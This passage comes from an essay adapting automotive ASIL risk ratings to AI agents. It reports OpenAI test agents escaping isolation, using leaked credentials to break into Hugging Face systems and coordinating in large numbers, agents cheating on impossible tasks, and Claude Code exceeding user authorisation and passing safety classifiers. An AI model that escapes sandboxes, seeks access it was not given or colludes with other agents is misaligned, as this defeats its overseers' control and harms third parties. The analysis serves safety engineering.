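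The length of the runs and the number of deployments they come from can also change the class. ISO measures duration as a share of operating time, not of runs. If the production runs take 40 minutes on average and the others take 4, production runs take up 24% of the operating time, which is E4. The 2,000 runs also have to come from one deployment, meaning one configuration with one job and one set of permissions. If they came from 50 deployments, each would average 1.2 production runs a week, which is E3 by frequency.

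### Which basis suits which harm

Cars can also get two different classes for one situation. In the examples that ISO (2018) gives for lorries, a long-haul lorry in reverse is E2 by duration and E4 by frequency, because it reverses briefly but on nearly every trip. ISO tells analysts to choose whichever basis is most appropriate. Werling and colleagues give a clearer way to choose, by writing out how each kind of failure leads to injury:

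$$\text{discrete: } (\lambda_s \cdot p_b)\cdot p_c \cdot p_i \qquad\qquad \text{continuous: } (p_s \cdot \lambda_b)\cdot p_c \cdot p_i$$

In the discrete case, a brief situation, such as a slower car cutting in, demands a correct response. The rate of injuries depends on how often the situation occurs ($\lambda_s$) and the chance of a wrong response each time ($p_b$). In the continuous case, such as following a lorry, the system could fail at any moment, so the rate of injuries depends on the share of time spent in the situation ($p_s$) and the rate of failures during it ($\lambda_b$). In each case, the two terms are multiplied together, then by the chance of a collision ($p_c$) and the chance that a collision causes injury ($p_i$).

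Most of an agent's actions are discrete. Each email could go to the wrong recipient, and each production run could delete the wrong table, so frequency is the better basis and the 60 runs a week are rated E4. Share of time suits an agent that works continuously, such as one that keeps adjusting the number of servers behind a shop's website. Its mistakes do harm while customers are ordering, so an analyst should count those hours.

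Some mistakes do harm only later. If an agent breaks the nightly backup, nobody is affected until someone needs to restore a file. For such faults, ISO estimates exposure as $\sigma \times T$, where $\sigma$ is how often the situation occurs and $T$ is how long the fault goes unnoticed. If people need the backup twice a year and the fault goes unnoticed for a week, exposure is 2 × 1/52, or about 4%. If it goes unnoticed for three months, the product is 0.5, which is too large for the approximation. If restores are needed at a constant rate, the exact figure is $1 - e^{-0.5}$, or 39%. Analysts can't shorten $T$ by assuming that the agent will check its own work, because ISO excludes the item's own safety mechanisms here too.

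### From exposure to a yearly chance

The exposure class leaves out the agent's error rate, but an assumed rate shows how much 60 runs a week can matter. Suppose the agent takes a wrong action in one of every 10,000 runs with production access, and that the errors are independent, so one tells us nothing about the next. There are 60 × 52 = 3,120 such runs a year. The chance that all of them go well is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 3,120 times, so the chance of at least one wrong action is

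$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{3120} \approx 1 - e^{-0.312} \approx 0.27$$

or about 27%. The expected number is 0.31 a year, or roughly one every three years.

An operator would struggle to confirm the assumed rate. They would need about 30,000 runs without an error to show with 95% confidence that it is no higher than one in 10,000. At 60 runs a week, that would take nearly ten years, and the operator would almost certainly change the model in that time. Tests outside production are faster, but they are useful only if the tasks resemble the real ones.

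### When nearly every run is exposed

A car encounters ice only on icy roads, but an agent given an administrator's key at setup has it on every run. All 2,000 runs then have production write access, so exposure is E4 on either basis. Likewise, if the agent is permanently connected to the company's email, every run can reach live recipients. Once every hazardous event is rated E4, exposure no longer helps prioritize them.

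Analysts can recover some of the differences by rating combinations of conditions. Czerny, Suchala and Runyon (2014), in *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination*, argue that a failure typically leads to harm only if several situations coincide, so rating them together is more accurate. For the coding assistant to cause harm by deleting a shared project folder, it must have write access and be deleting files, and other people must be using the folder.

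Analysts should count such combinations directly. Suppose all 2,000 runs have write access, 300 delete files and 100 touch a shared folder. If the logs show 60 runs that both delete files and touch a shared folder, the true share is 3%, which is E3. Multiplying the separate shares would give 15% × 5% = 0.75%, which is E2. The two results can differ because people may ask for a clean-up mainly when a shared folder is full.

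Adding too many conditions can lower the rating unfairly, although ISO 26262 allows QM for an event rated S3 and C3 if it requires several unlikely situations that together are rarer than E1. One of its examples is a crash that leaves the car partly in water with its high-voltage system partially exposed. Werling and colleagues' test is a useful limit here because it counts only conditions that change the harm. "Other people are using the folder" therefore belongs in the combination, but "the user's request was ambiguous" does not, since it only makes the mistake more likely.

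The operator can also reduce exposure. If the agent gets the production key only for the 60 tasks that need it, exposure falls from 100% of runs to 3%. Analysts can reasonably count this reduction because a service outside the agent issues the key, but only if the agent can't get the key another way.

### When the agent looks for access

Exposure is endogenous when it depends on the behaviour of the system being rated. This already happens to some extent with automated cars. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) notes that a car's exposure to different scenarios depends on the system driving it. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) warns that traffic data from human drivers may not fit automated vehicles, which may drive differently. If a cautious automated car leaves large gaps, other cars may cut in more often.

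An agent can change its exposure far more, because it can look for access, credentials or recipients that nobody meant to give it. The clearest evidence is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack software. METR evaluates AI systems, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that many of the agents began looking for ways to cheat, usually after receiving a task that had mistakenly been made impossible.

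OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. Its technical report describes how the agents gained internet access anyway, then used credentials that other people had left exposed online. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained the equivalent of administrator rights over one group of servers. An analyst working only from the intended configuration would have had good reason to rate internet access E0.

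The logs would have supported a different exposure rating. OpenAI reports that agents in training runs reached the internet by an unintended route in May, and that others took over an internal service in late June. OpenAI removed a credential shared by many workloads and blocked the paths it knew about, but agents found another way within days of the tests resuming. Analysts should therefore compare the permissions an agent is supposed to have with the access that appears in its logs, and base the rating on whichever is greater. They should reassess exposure after each model update, since a new model may look for access where the old one gave up.

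When an agent helps create its own exposure, it is also unsafe to multiply average exposure by an average error rate. In a hypothetical example, an agent seeks extra access mainly when it can't finish its task.

| | Share of runs | Runs in which the agent obtains extra access | Wrong actions per run with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked tasks | 1% | 50% | 10% |
| Other tasks | 99% | 1% | 0.01% |

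Average exposure is about 1.5%. A tester who gave the access to a random sample of runs would find an average error rate of 0.11%. Multiplying the two predicts one wrong action in about 61,000 runs. The actual figure is

$$0.01 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.99 \times 0.01 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.0005$$

or one in 2,000, about thirty times as many, because the agent obtains access in just those runs where it is most likely to misuse it. Werling and colleagues recommend cautious estimates or separate sub-scenarios when several probabilities depend on a common factor. For an agent, that means rating blocked tasks as a situation of their own, even though a blocked task looks like the sort of condition that only provokes a failure. It belongs in the rating because it also changes the agent's access.

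### When copies fail together

Under ISO 26262, analysts ignore fleet size when they rate exposure. This sensibly prevents a manufacturer from arguing for a lower exposure class because only a few cars have the faulty part. But it also prevents analysts from raising the class when many copies could fail at once. They have more reason to raise it for software agents, because copies of one model have the same training, and often the same instructions and credentials, so a request that misleads one copy may mislead many.

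Shared failures lower the 27% figure. Suppose the 60 production runs in each week either all go wrong or all go well, with the same one-in-10,000 chance of going wrong. There are now 52 independent chances of failure a year instead of 3,120, so the chance of any failure falls to $1 - 0.9999^{52}$, or about 0.5%. The expected number of wrong actions is still 0.31 a year, but they come 60 at a time. An operator who tracked only the chance of at least one failure would think the agent with shared failures much safer.

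Safety engineers usually make rare failures rarer by using components that fail independently. In one example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors missed 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. Werling and colleagues assume these errors are independent because a camera, a lidar and a radar work differently. On that assumption, the car fails to brake about once in 90,000 encounters. If the sensors tended to miss the same pedestrians, it could fail about once in 500. Three copies of one language model checking each other's work would be closer to sensors that miss the same pedestrians.

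METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board before and during the Hugging Face incident, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These numbers are approximate, partly because METR relied on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. The 700 are 58% of the agents on the board, but a much smaller share of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. If the total was at least 20,000, then at most about 6% used the board and 3.5% joined the attack.

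The agents shared information and assigned each other tasks, so the incident doesn't show how strongly failures are correlated among copies of a model that have no contact. The agents also ran on more than one model, and many had the same kind of broken task. They didn't all behave alike. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, posted on the forum LessWrong, describes one that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. Still, it would make no sense to treat 700 participants as 700 unrelated errors.

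A practical solution is to keep ISO's rule for ordinary mistakes and add a separate hazardous event for a failure shared by many copies of the agent. The exposure rating for that event is based on how often something happens that could affect many copies at once, such as a model update, a change to their common instructions or a batch of impossible tasks. A monthly model update is E3 by frequency. The severity rating should cover everything the affected copies can reach between them.

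### When an attacker chooses the moment

How often a condition occurs naturally is a poor guide to how often a deliberate attack will meet it, because an attacker can wait or keep trying. If 3% of runs have production access, an accident in a single run has a 3% chance of occurring with that access, but an instruction planted in a file that 100 runs read has a 95% chance of reaching at least one run with it ($1 - 0.97^{100}$), assuming that access is spread evenly.

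In the entry for an attack, analysts should replace exposure with either attack feasibility, as in ISO/SAE 21434, or evidence of actual exploitation. For published software vulnerabilities, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model that FIRST makes available, provides such evidence. An EPSS score is the probability that someone will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days (GitHub, 2024). GitHub's example has a score of 90.5% and is at the 95th percentile, meaning 95% of other vulnerabilities are less likely to be exploited. Only the probability is useful here, since a vulnerability can rank high just because attackers ignore most of the others.

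Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the version announced for June 2026 covers more than 318,000 published vulnerabilities. It scored 0.633, up from 0.514 for the previous version, on a measure where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1. Empirical Security trains the model and ran this comparison itself, so an independent test would be more convincing. It makes a stronger case for using such predictions at all, pointing out that fixing everything with a CVSS score of 7.0 or higher means acting on more than half of all published vulnerabilities, although attackers exploit only a small fraction of them.

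EPSS has large gaps when applied to agents. It predicts whether a vulnerability will be exploited somewhere in the world, not against a particular company. It covers only published vulnerabilities, so it had no score for the previously unknown flaw that OpenAI's agents used to reach the internet. It also has nothing to score when an attacker hides an instruction in an ordinary email. For such attacks, an operator can judge feasibility and count the planted instructions found in the agent's incoming text, though the count misses well-hidden ones.

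Some events need both kinds of rating. The deletion of the shared project folder needs one entry for a mistake, rated by natural exposure, and another for a planted instruction, rated by feasibility or observed exploitation. A single attack may also need both if it depends on a condition the attacker can't create or wait for. Suppose a fraudster can alter a supplier's bank details for only a day before someone notices, and the agent pays suppliers once a month. Feasibility describes how easily the fraudster can change the record, but the payment schedule limits how often the change could lead to a loss.

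## Rating controllability when nobody is at the wheel

Controllability is the chance that people avert the harm once something has gone wrong. When an agent makes a mistake, there may be nobody watching, but someone may still have hours to notice and correct it. Analysts therefore have to work out who could act, what would alert them and how long they would have.

### How engineers rate drivers

*Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) traces the automotive controllability rating to DRIVE, a group of European research projects from the early 1990s. DRIVE sorted hazardous events into five levels, from nuisance to uncontrollable. A later project, CAST, simulated vehicle failures and found that the results correlated with engineers' earlier desk-based ratings. Ratings still depend heavily on experts who know the feature and how the vehicle handles. Monkhouse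 considers this workable in an industry that has changed its products slowly and kept much the same controls for a century.

Engineers can also test drivers. The industry's *Code of Practice ADAS* (2009), for driver assistance systems, covers tests with subjects and evaluation by experts. EUCAR's *CoP ADF* (2022), a similar code for automated driving, also has a chapter on controllability. By convention, a trial with 20 participants supports a C2 rating if all 20 avoid harm. However, that result shows with 95% confidence only that at least 86% of drivers can avoid harm, which is short of the 90% in the definition of C2. If the true figure were 86%, a random sample of 20 would still all succeed about 5% of the time. At the same confidence level, showing 90% takes 29 drivers without a failure, and showing the 99% needed for C1 takes 299.

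The participants also have to resemble real drivers. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a simulator experiment on partially automated driving with 24 participants, none of whom could wear glasses. They also had similar backgrounds, so the paper presents its results as preliminary evidence for an evaluation method rather than as findings about drivers in general.

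Once engineers know what drivers can handle, they can design within that limit. Monkhouse gives the example of an engine that must not exceed the acceleration the driver asked for by more than 1.5 metres per second squared for longer than one second. A monitor compares the engine's output with the pedal position and cuts the power if necessary. An operator could limit an agent similarly. If the file server accepts only 20 deletions a minute from the agent's account, someone has a chance to notice before a folder of 5,000 files is empty.

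### When the driver stops driving

Monkhouse identifies three assumptions behind the usual ratings: the driver is always in control of the car and responsible for it, the driver knows what the car and the traffic are doing, and a faulty system can safely switch itself off and leave the driver to carry on. Automation weakens all three. Schildbach writes that the controllability rating generally rises to C3 at automation level 3 or higher (level 5 is full automation), because the person in the car may be unable to take over. The occupant might be blind, for example, or never have learned to drive.

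Rating everything C3 is cautious, but controllability then no longer distinguishes one event from another. An agent that always holds its permissions may already be E4 for every event, so the level would depend on severity alone. A company that could restore its database in ten minutes would get the same result as one with no backup.

Monkhouse argues for extending controllability to shared control, where a person and an automated system drive together. Hazards can then come from the division of work, for example when the driver believes the car is still steering after it has handed steering back. She proposes specifying who does which driving tasks and then analysing the arrangement with STPA. Her case studies show that the method can work, but she says practising engineers still need to test it. The same problem can arise between an agent and its user if each assumes the other has checked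 the backup.

For vehicles with no driver, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, replace the driver's reaction with two other properties. Transferability describes how reliably the vehicle can hand control to a fallback system and reach a safe state before the fault becomes dangerous. Predictability describes how well pedestrians and other drivers can anticipate what the vehicle will do. Each has four classes, numbered 0 to 3, and the combined class is

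$$C_u = \min(3,\ T + \Delta_P)$$

where $T$ is the transferability class and $\Delta_P$ is a penalty of 0 for the two best predictability classes, 1 for the next and 2 for the worst. A car with a flawless fallback whose movements nobody can read would therefore get C2. Shinde and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration, and they would report its result alongside the ISO 26262 rating, not in place of it. They present no trial of the scheme.

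Their rules about evidence are more useful for agents than the formula. They distinguish the fallback an engineer designed from the one a vehicle can achieve in a given scene, since a plan to stop on the hard shoulder fails if the shoulder is blocked. A company's recovery plan can also fail if the only person with the password is unavailable. They also base the class on the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate, so a few successful tests are not enough to justify a favourable class.

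ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, uses the term "controllability" more broadly than ISO 26262 does, to mean that someone outside a system can intervene in its operation. A system with a stop button is controllable in this sense even if nobody would press the button in time. An ISO 26262 rating also requires an estimate of how often the intervention would work.

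### Who could act, and at what stage

With a software agent, no single person takes the driver's place, but several people may each have a chance to avert the harm at a different stage.

| Stage | Who usually acts | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Approve before | The user, or a second reviewer | A clear view of the action and its target, and the power to refuse it |
| Interrupt during | The operator watching the run | An action that lasts long enough to notice and stop |
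| Undo after | The owner of the affected system | An earlier copy that the agent cannot alter |
| Contain downstream | The recipient | A warning before they act on the output or pass it on |

The wholesaler's wrong pack size shows how these chances can be lost one after another. A colleague could have checked the new figure before it went into the product table. Nobody could have interrupted the change, because it took a fraction of a second. The wholesaler could have corrected the table later if anyone had compared it with the stock in the warehouse. The pharmacist had the last chance to catch the mistake, but had only the false figure to work from. A stage should therefore receive credit only if someone is present and has information that would reveal the mistake.

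An approval prompt built into the agent does not count toward controllability. Approval can count if something outside the agent enforces it, such as a deployment system that blocks any change without a second person's signature. The agent's credential must not allow it to sign for that person or turn off the requirement.

The agent may also stop and ask for help. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is useful, but analysts should leave it out of the rating, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may not realise it needs to ask.

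### Detection, reaction and the deadline

After the agent has acted, people can avert the harm only if

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{react}} < t_{\text{irreversible}}$$

where $t_{\text{detect}}$ is the time until someone notices the problem, $t_{\text{react}}$ is the further time until their response has worked, and $t_{\text{irreversible}}$ is the time until nobody can avert the harm any longer. All three start to matter when the wrong action takes effect. Shinde and colleagues likewise record when a vehicle detects a fault, when it begins its fallback and when it reaches safety. The last of these is easy to forget for software. A restore that begins within five minutes but runs for six hours has a reaction time of more than six hours.

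Three invented cases show how much the deadline can vary.

| Wrong action | Time to notice | Time to fix | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases a faulty shop website to 1% of customers | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 30 minutes, when everyone gets the new version | In time for the other 99% |
| Deletes the live orders table at 2 a.m. | 6 hours, when staff arrive | 3 hours | 8 hours, when the warehouse starts packing | An hour too late |
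| Emails a colleague's medical details to the office | 10 minutes | Not possible | 1 minute, when someone reads the message | Too late |

The staged release works because the operator built in a delay. The fault still reaches the first customers, but someone has 23 minutes to spare before it reaches the others. If the agent could release to everyone at once or skip the waiting period, that margin would disappear.

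In the database case, detection takes most of the time. An alert at 2:10 would let an on-call engineer finish the restore soon after 5 a.m., even if the restore itself were no faster. Deletions can also have a second deadline, when the backups expire. If the company keeps backups for 30 days and nobody opens the deleted archive until day 45, the last good copy is already gone.

The deadline for recalling or correcting a message depends on its content. Once a colleague has read the medical details, nobody can make them private again. A message with the wrong meeting time does no harm until someone acts on it, so the sender may have hours to correct it. A mail server that holds messages for a minute before sending would help in both cases, but only if someone checks the messages during that minute.

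The agent has to wait for approval, so reviewers have time to decide, though they can still make mistakes. Interruption has the tightest deadline. Anthropic found that a typical turn in Claude Code, the stretch of work between the user's request and the agent's next stop, lasted about 45 seconds, and that one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. A long turn gives an operator time to stop a series of mistakes, but a single deletion within it may finish before anyone has read the command.

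### Combining the stages

Suppose that independent reviewers stop 60% of an agent's wrong actions, and that the company can restore the data in time after 90% of the rest. Out of 100 wrong actions, reviewers stop 60 and let 40 through. Backups put right 36 of those 40, and four cause the harm. The share averted is

$$1 - (1 - 0.6)(1 - 0.9) = 0.96$$

or 96%, which is C2.

Suppose the agent's credential can also delete the backups. One mistaken command could then destroy the data and every copy, so an analyst can't count the backups. Even with the same model, task and reviewers, the share averted falls to the reviewers' 60%, which is C3, and the number of harmful actions rises from four in 100 to 40.

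The calculation assumes independence, meaning that backups work as often on the mistakes reviewers miss as on mistakes in general. This may well be false. Reviewers will probably spot a command that deletes a whole database and miss one that changes a few prices, and the changed prices may also go unnoticed until the good backups have expired. If backups fix only half of the mistakes that reviewers miss, the total is 60% + 20% = 80%, which is C3. In this example, the rating stays at C2 only if backups fix at least 75% of the missed mistakes.

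If the 90% comes from ten restore drills with nine successes, the true rate could be as low as 61% at 95% confidence. Using that lower bound, as Shinde and colleagues recommend, gives a total of 84%, which is C3 again, even if the reviewers' 60% is exactly right. A company that wants credit for its backups has to test them more than ten times, preferably on the kinds of mistakes its reviewers miss.

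### How people supervise coding agents

The assumed 60% for reviewers also needs checking against what people do. By default, Claude Code originally asked the user's permission before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

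A high approval rate does not show that users miss errors. If $q$ is the share of proposed actions that are wrong, $h$ the share of wrong actions that users reject, and $f$ the share of good actions they reject, the overall rejection rate is

$$q\,h + (1 - q)\,f$$

Suppose 3% of proposals are wrong. Users who reject exactly those proposals approve 97% of prompts, but so do users who pay no attention and reject 3% at random. Controllability depends on $h$, which the approval rate alone does not determine.

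Anthropic measured $h$ more directly in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that people stop reading the prompts as they see more of them.

This study is the closest thing to a driver trial for agents, with about 50 times as many participants as the automotive convention requires, but its conditions were artificial. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose by approving. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic also ran the study to support replacing manual approval with its own product. Even so, 13.6% is so far below 90% that moderate bias in either direction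 would leave the rating at C3.

Replacing the assumed reviewer rate of 60% with the measured 13.6% in the earlier calculation gives 91% averted. The rating is still C2 because backups that work 90% of the time reach that class by themselves. If the backups worked 85% of the time, the total would be 94% (C2) with the assumed reviewer rate and 87% (C3) with the measured one.

Auto mode, the product Anthropic was promoting, uses a separate model, called a classifier, to check each action and block those it classes as dangerous. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that this is better than constant prompts but notes that 11% of the commands would still have gone through. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real cases of Claude Code going beyond what its user had authorised,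 the classifier missed 17%, though with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says that in the missed cases the classifier usually identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. It advises against using auto mode as a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

The experiment also tests whether people and the classifier miss commands independently. People caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the commands. Together, people and the classifier would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. If their misses were independent, multiplying their miss rates predicts that they would have caught 90.5%. The difference is small, but the first figure falls in C3 and the second in C2. In any case, an analyst rating Claude Code should leave the classifier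 out, because it is part of the product.

Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. It also found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, user interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but interruptions do not measure caught errors either. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, which could include catching a dangerous action. Other users interrupted because the agent was slow, they already had enough help, or they wanted to do the next step themselves. Nobody knows how many harmful actions the same users failed to interrupt.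 Barrett and colleagues describe "passive loss of control", in which people gradually stop exercising meaningful oversight. The figures on automatic approval would also fit that account.

Opportunities to step in are also becoming rarer. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions under auto mode than under the previous default. This is good for productivity, and fewer prompts may mean that people read the remaining ones. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but people evidently read the plans. The experiment would be worth repeating with a dangerous step hidden in a plan.

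Broader figures give only limited reassurance. From nearly a million tool calls made by customers' own agents, Anthropic estimates that 73% had a human in the loop in some way and only 0.8% were irreversible. Claude classified the calls individually, often without seeing the surrounding system, so it could label a deletion reversible when the customer had no backup. The figures also don't show whether a human was present for the irreversible calls. At the average rate, an agent that makes 2,000 calls a day would take 16 irreversible actions daily.

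For an ordinary permission prompt, then, an analyst should assume that the user catches few wrong actions, perhaps one in ten, and should ask for evidence before assuming a higher rate. An operator can get that evidence the way the experiment did, by slipping harmless imitations of dangerous requests into the normal review queue and counting how many the reviewers refuse.

### Whether reversibility belongs under severity

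In a three-factor rating, counting reversibility under severity as well as controllability lets one safeguard count twice. The argument for including it in severity is that a loss nobody can undo is worse than one somebody can, and many scales do include it. When Anthropic graded real coding sessions for harm, a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace scored 0 and irreversible harm to the whole company scored 10. Owiredu-Ashley's levels also place irreversible actions above reversible ones. This is reasonable for a scale that has no separate rating for controllability.

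Suppose a deletion with no backup is rated S3, E4 and C3. These add up to 10, which is ASIL D. The company then sets up a backup that the agent can't access. If the analyst lowers controllability to C2 because someone can restore the data, the sum is 9, or ASIL C. If the analyst also lowers severity to S2 because the loss is now reversible, the sum is 8, or ASIL B, so one backup has lowered the rating by two levels.

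ISO 26262 itself provides a stronger objection to counting data restoration as controllability. S2 and S3 differ partly in whether the victim will probably survive, which depends on medical treatment, and nobody counts the hospital as controllability. But medical treatment follows an injury, whereas controllability is about preventing one, as a driver does by braking in time. Restoring data can prevent harm or repair it afterwards. If an administrator restores the designer's project folder overnight, before anyone needs it, there is no harm. If eight people lose a morning's work first, the restore prevents a permanent loss but not the lost morning. The analyst should then enter the lost morning as a separate, milder event and give the restore no controllability credit for it.

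To avoid counting anything twice, severity is rated as though nobody responds to the mistake. A person's ability to undo it counts towards controllability, but only for the harm that the response would prevent. A limit that works without anyone reacting, such as the bank's cap on transfers, counts towards severity, provided that it lies outside the agent. The CVSS Recovery metric splits the same way. Automatic recovery can reduce severity, recovery by a user counts towards controllability, and an irrecoverable effect gets no credit for recovery.

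A safeguard can also be counted twice after the rating is finished. Shinde and colleagues prohibit engineers from using a fallback to improve the controllability class and then counting it again as a measure that satisfies the resulting ASIL. They allow an exception if the fallback's availability is part of the item's definition and the engineers can justify it for that event. For an agent, the simplest practice is to record where each safeguard was credited. If the event was rated C2 because of the backup, that rating depends on the agent's credential having no access to the backup, and the analyst has to rate the event again if anyone later grants that access.

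## Combining the three ratings and deciding what the result requires

Analysts read an ASIL from a table, but the table follows a sum, and the sum makes good sense for exposure and controllability. The chance that a fault leads to harm depends on the share of time the car spends in the situation, $e$, multiplied by the share of people who fail to avert the harm, $c$. Logarithms turn that multiplication into addition:

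$$\log_{10}(e \times c) = \log_{10} e + \log_{10} c$$

The class numbers behave roughly like these logarithms, because each step in exposure or controllability stands for about a factor of ten. (Electronic Design notes that the 2011 edition gives the step as "an order of magnitude" without specifying whether that means a factor of two or ten, so readers must infer ten from the examples.) If a situation takes up 5% of operating time and 50% of drivers fail to avert the harm, the product is 2.5%. The product is the same if the situation takes up 50% of operating time and 5% of drivers fail. The classes are E3 and C3 in the first case and E4 and C2 in the second, and both pairs add up to 6.

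*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes all three scales as logarithmic, but S1 to S3 are kinds of injury, and a light injury is not inherently a tenth of a severe one. In the table, a step of severity still offsets a step of exposure. An event with S1, E4 and C3 gets ASIL B, and so does one with S3, E2 and C3. Two steps of exposure are about a factor of a hundred, so a life-threatening injury in effect counts as about a hundred light ones. That may be reasonable, but it is a value judgment. If analysts used logarithmic severity classes for financial losses, the sum of the three ratings would approximate the logarithm of the expected loss, leaving out the error rate.

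### The case against arithmetic with ranks

Class numbers are ordinal, like finishing positions in a race. Krisper argues that adding or multiplying them is therefore undefined. Writing "high risk" and "moderate impact" as 3 and 2 makes it seem plausible to multiply them, though nobody would multiply the words.

Even where the steps are tenfold, sorting events into classes can rank them in the wrong order. For example, two potentially fatal events might have the same failure rate. The first has 12% exposure and 12% of drivers fail to avert it, so its ratings of E4 and C3 make it ASIL D. The second has 9% exposure and 90% of drivers fail to avert it, so its ratings of E3 and C3 make it ASIL C. Multiplying exposure by the share of drivers who fail gives 1.4% for the first and 8.1% for the second, so the event with the lower ASIL is more than five times as likely to hurt someone.

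*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that tables that combine frequency with severity generally have this weakness. A typical table can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. If the more severe hazards are also less frequent, the table's rankings can be worse than random. Agent hazards may often follow this pattern, because a sensible operator gives dangerous permissions to few runs.

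Small, frequent harms are also easy to underrate. Krisper repeats an example of two fuel leaks, one that spills an ounce five times an hour and one that spills ten pounds once a week. MIL-STD-882C, an older edition of the US military standard, would rate the small leak Medium and the large one High, although the small leak loses 52.5 pounds a week. An agent that gets every invoice slightly wrong is a similar case.

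According to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute have made a related criticism of CVSS, that too many organisations treat the base score as a measure of their own risk. In *Time to Change the CVSS?*, Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2021) returned to the question of reform. NIST (2022) acknowledges that critics find parts of the version 3 formula unintuitive and unjustified.

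Julian Talbot (2018) accepts that risk matrices can mislead, but he values the discussion they provoke, sometimes more than the rating itself, and finds that they keep a workshop focused on the highest priorities. Cox recommends using matrices cautiously and carefully explaining the judgments behind each one, but does not call for abolishing them. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, by Mell, Spring and colleagues, examines whether the CVSS formula captures the opinions of the experts who maintain it. This is a fair way to test a formula, but agreement wouldn't show that the experts are right about the harm. NIST asked readers of the paper's 2022 draft for data that could serve as ground truth.

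ISO 26262 can also be defended on the ground that its table doesn't require anyone to add the ratings. The table needs only ranks, as long as a worse class never leads to a lower level, a condition that Shinde and colleagues state for their revised controllability rating. Experts can then judge each of the 36 combinations separately. The sum that Schildbach gives is a convenient way to remember their judgments for cars. A company that redefines the classes for agents should check those judgments again, because the sum may no longer match them.

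### One permission can change all three ratings

Suppose an operator widens an agent's delete permission from one folder to the whole organisation.

| | One folder | Whole organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S2: a team loses work that it can rebuild with effort | S3: the company loses records it may not survive without |
| Exposure | E3: colleagues are using the folder during 3% of runs | E4: someone is using the files during every run |
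| Controllability | C2: an administrator restores the files in time after 95% of mistakes | C3: the agent can delete the backups too |
| Sum | 7 (ASIL A) | 10 (ASIL D) |

The rating jumps from A to D because the potential loss is larger, the dangerous situation is more common and recovery is less likely. The effects of these changes multiply, so raising all three ratings doesn't count the same risk three times. However, an analyst may notice only one of the changes. Updating severity alone gives a sum of 8, or ASIL B, and the event would get far less attention than it needs.

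The three ratings may also stop providing separate information. Krisper notes that if two scales always show the same value, one of them is enough. If the breadth of an agent's permissions raises or lowers all three ratings together, a company's events will tend to cluster near QM or near D, and the level will mostly reflect how much access each agent has. The sum also cannot exceed 10, so extending the same permission to customers' files would leave the event at D.

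Analysts can handle the dependence among the ratings by working in a fixed order. They first write down the agent's permissions and reach, then rate the severity of the worst credible outcome, then the exposure to that outcome, and finally the chance of averting it with those permissions in place. If the permissions change, they revisit all three ratings.

### Asking questions in order

A decision tree builds this order into the method. The best-known one in security is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which the Software Engineering Institute created in 2019 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). SSVC considers whether attackers are exploiting a flaw, how the flaw affects safety and how widespread the affected product is (CISA, *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*). *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring,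 Householder and colleagues, 2021) sets out version 2.0, which distinguishes between groups of stakeholders because they face different decisions. The goals in CERT/CC's *representing information* include using qualitative inputs, producing decisions as outputs and not switching to calculation without justification.

A small tree for an agent's actions might look like this:

1. Could the worst credible outcome kill or ruin someone, destroy the organisation, or disclose highly sensitive information? If not, ordinary controls are enough.
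2. If so, is there a way to avert the harm that the agent cannot disable? If not, the agent does not get the permission.
3. If there is, has the operator tested it within the deadline? If so, the operator can deploy in stages. If not, the agent works only on a copy.

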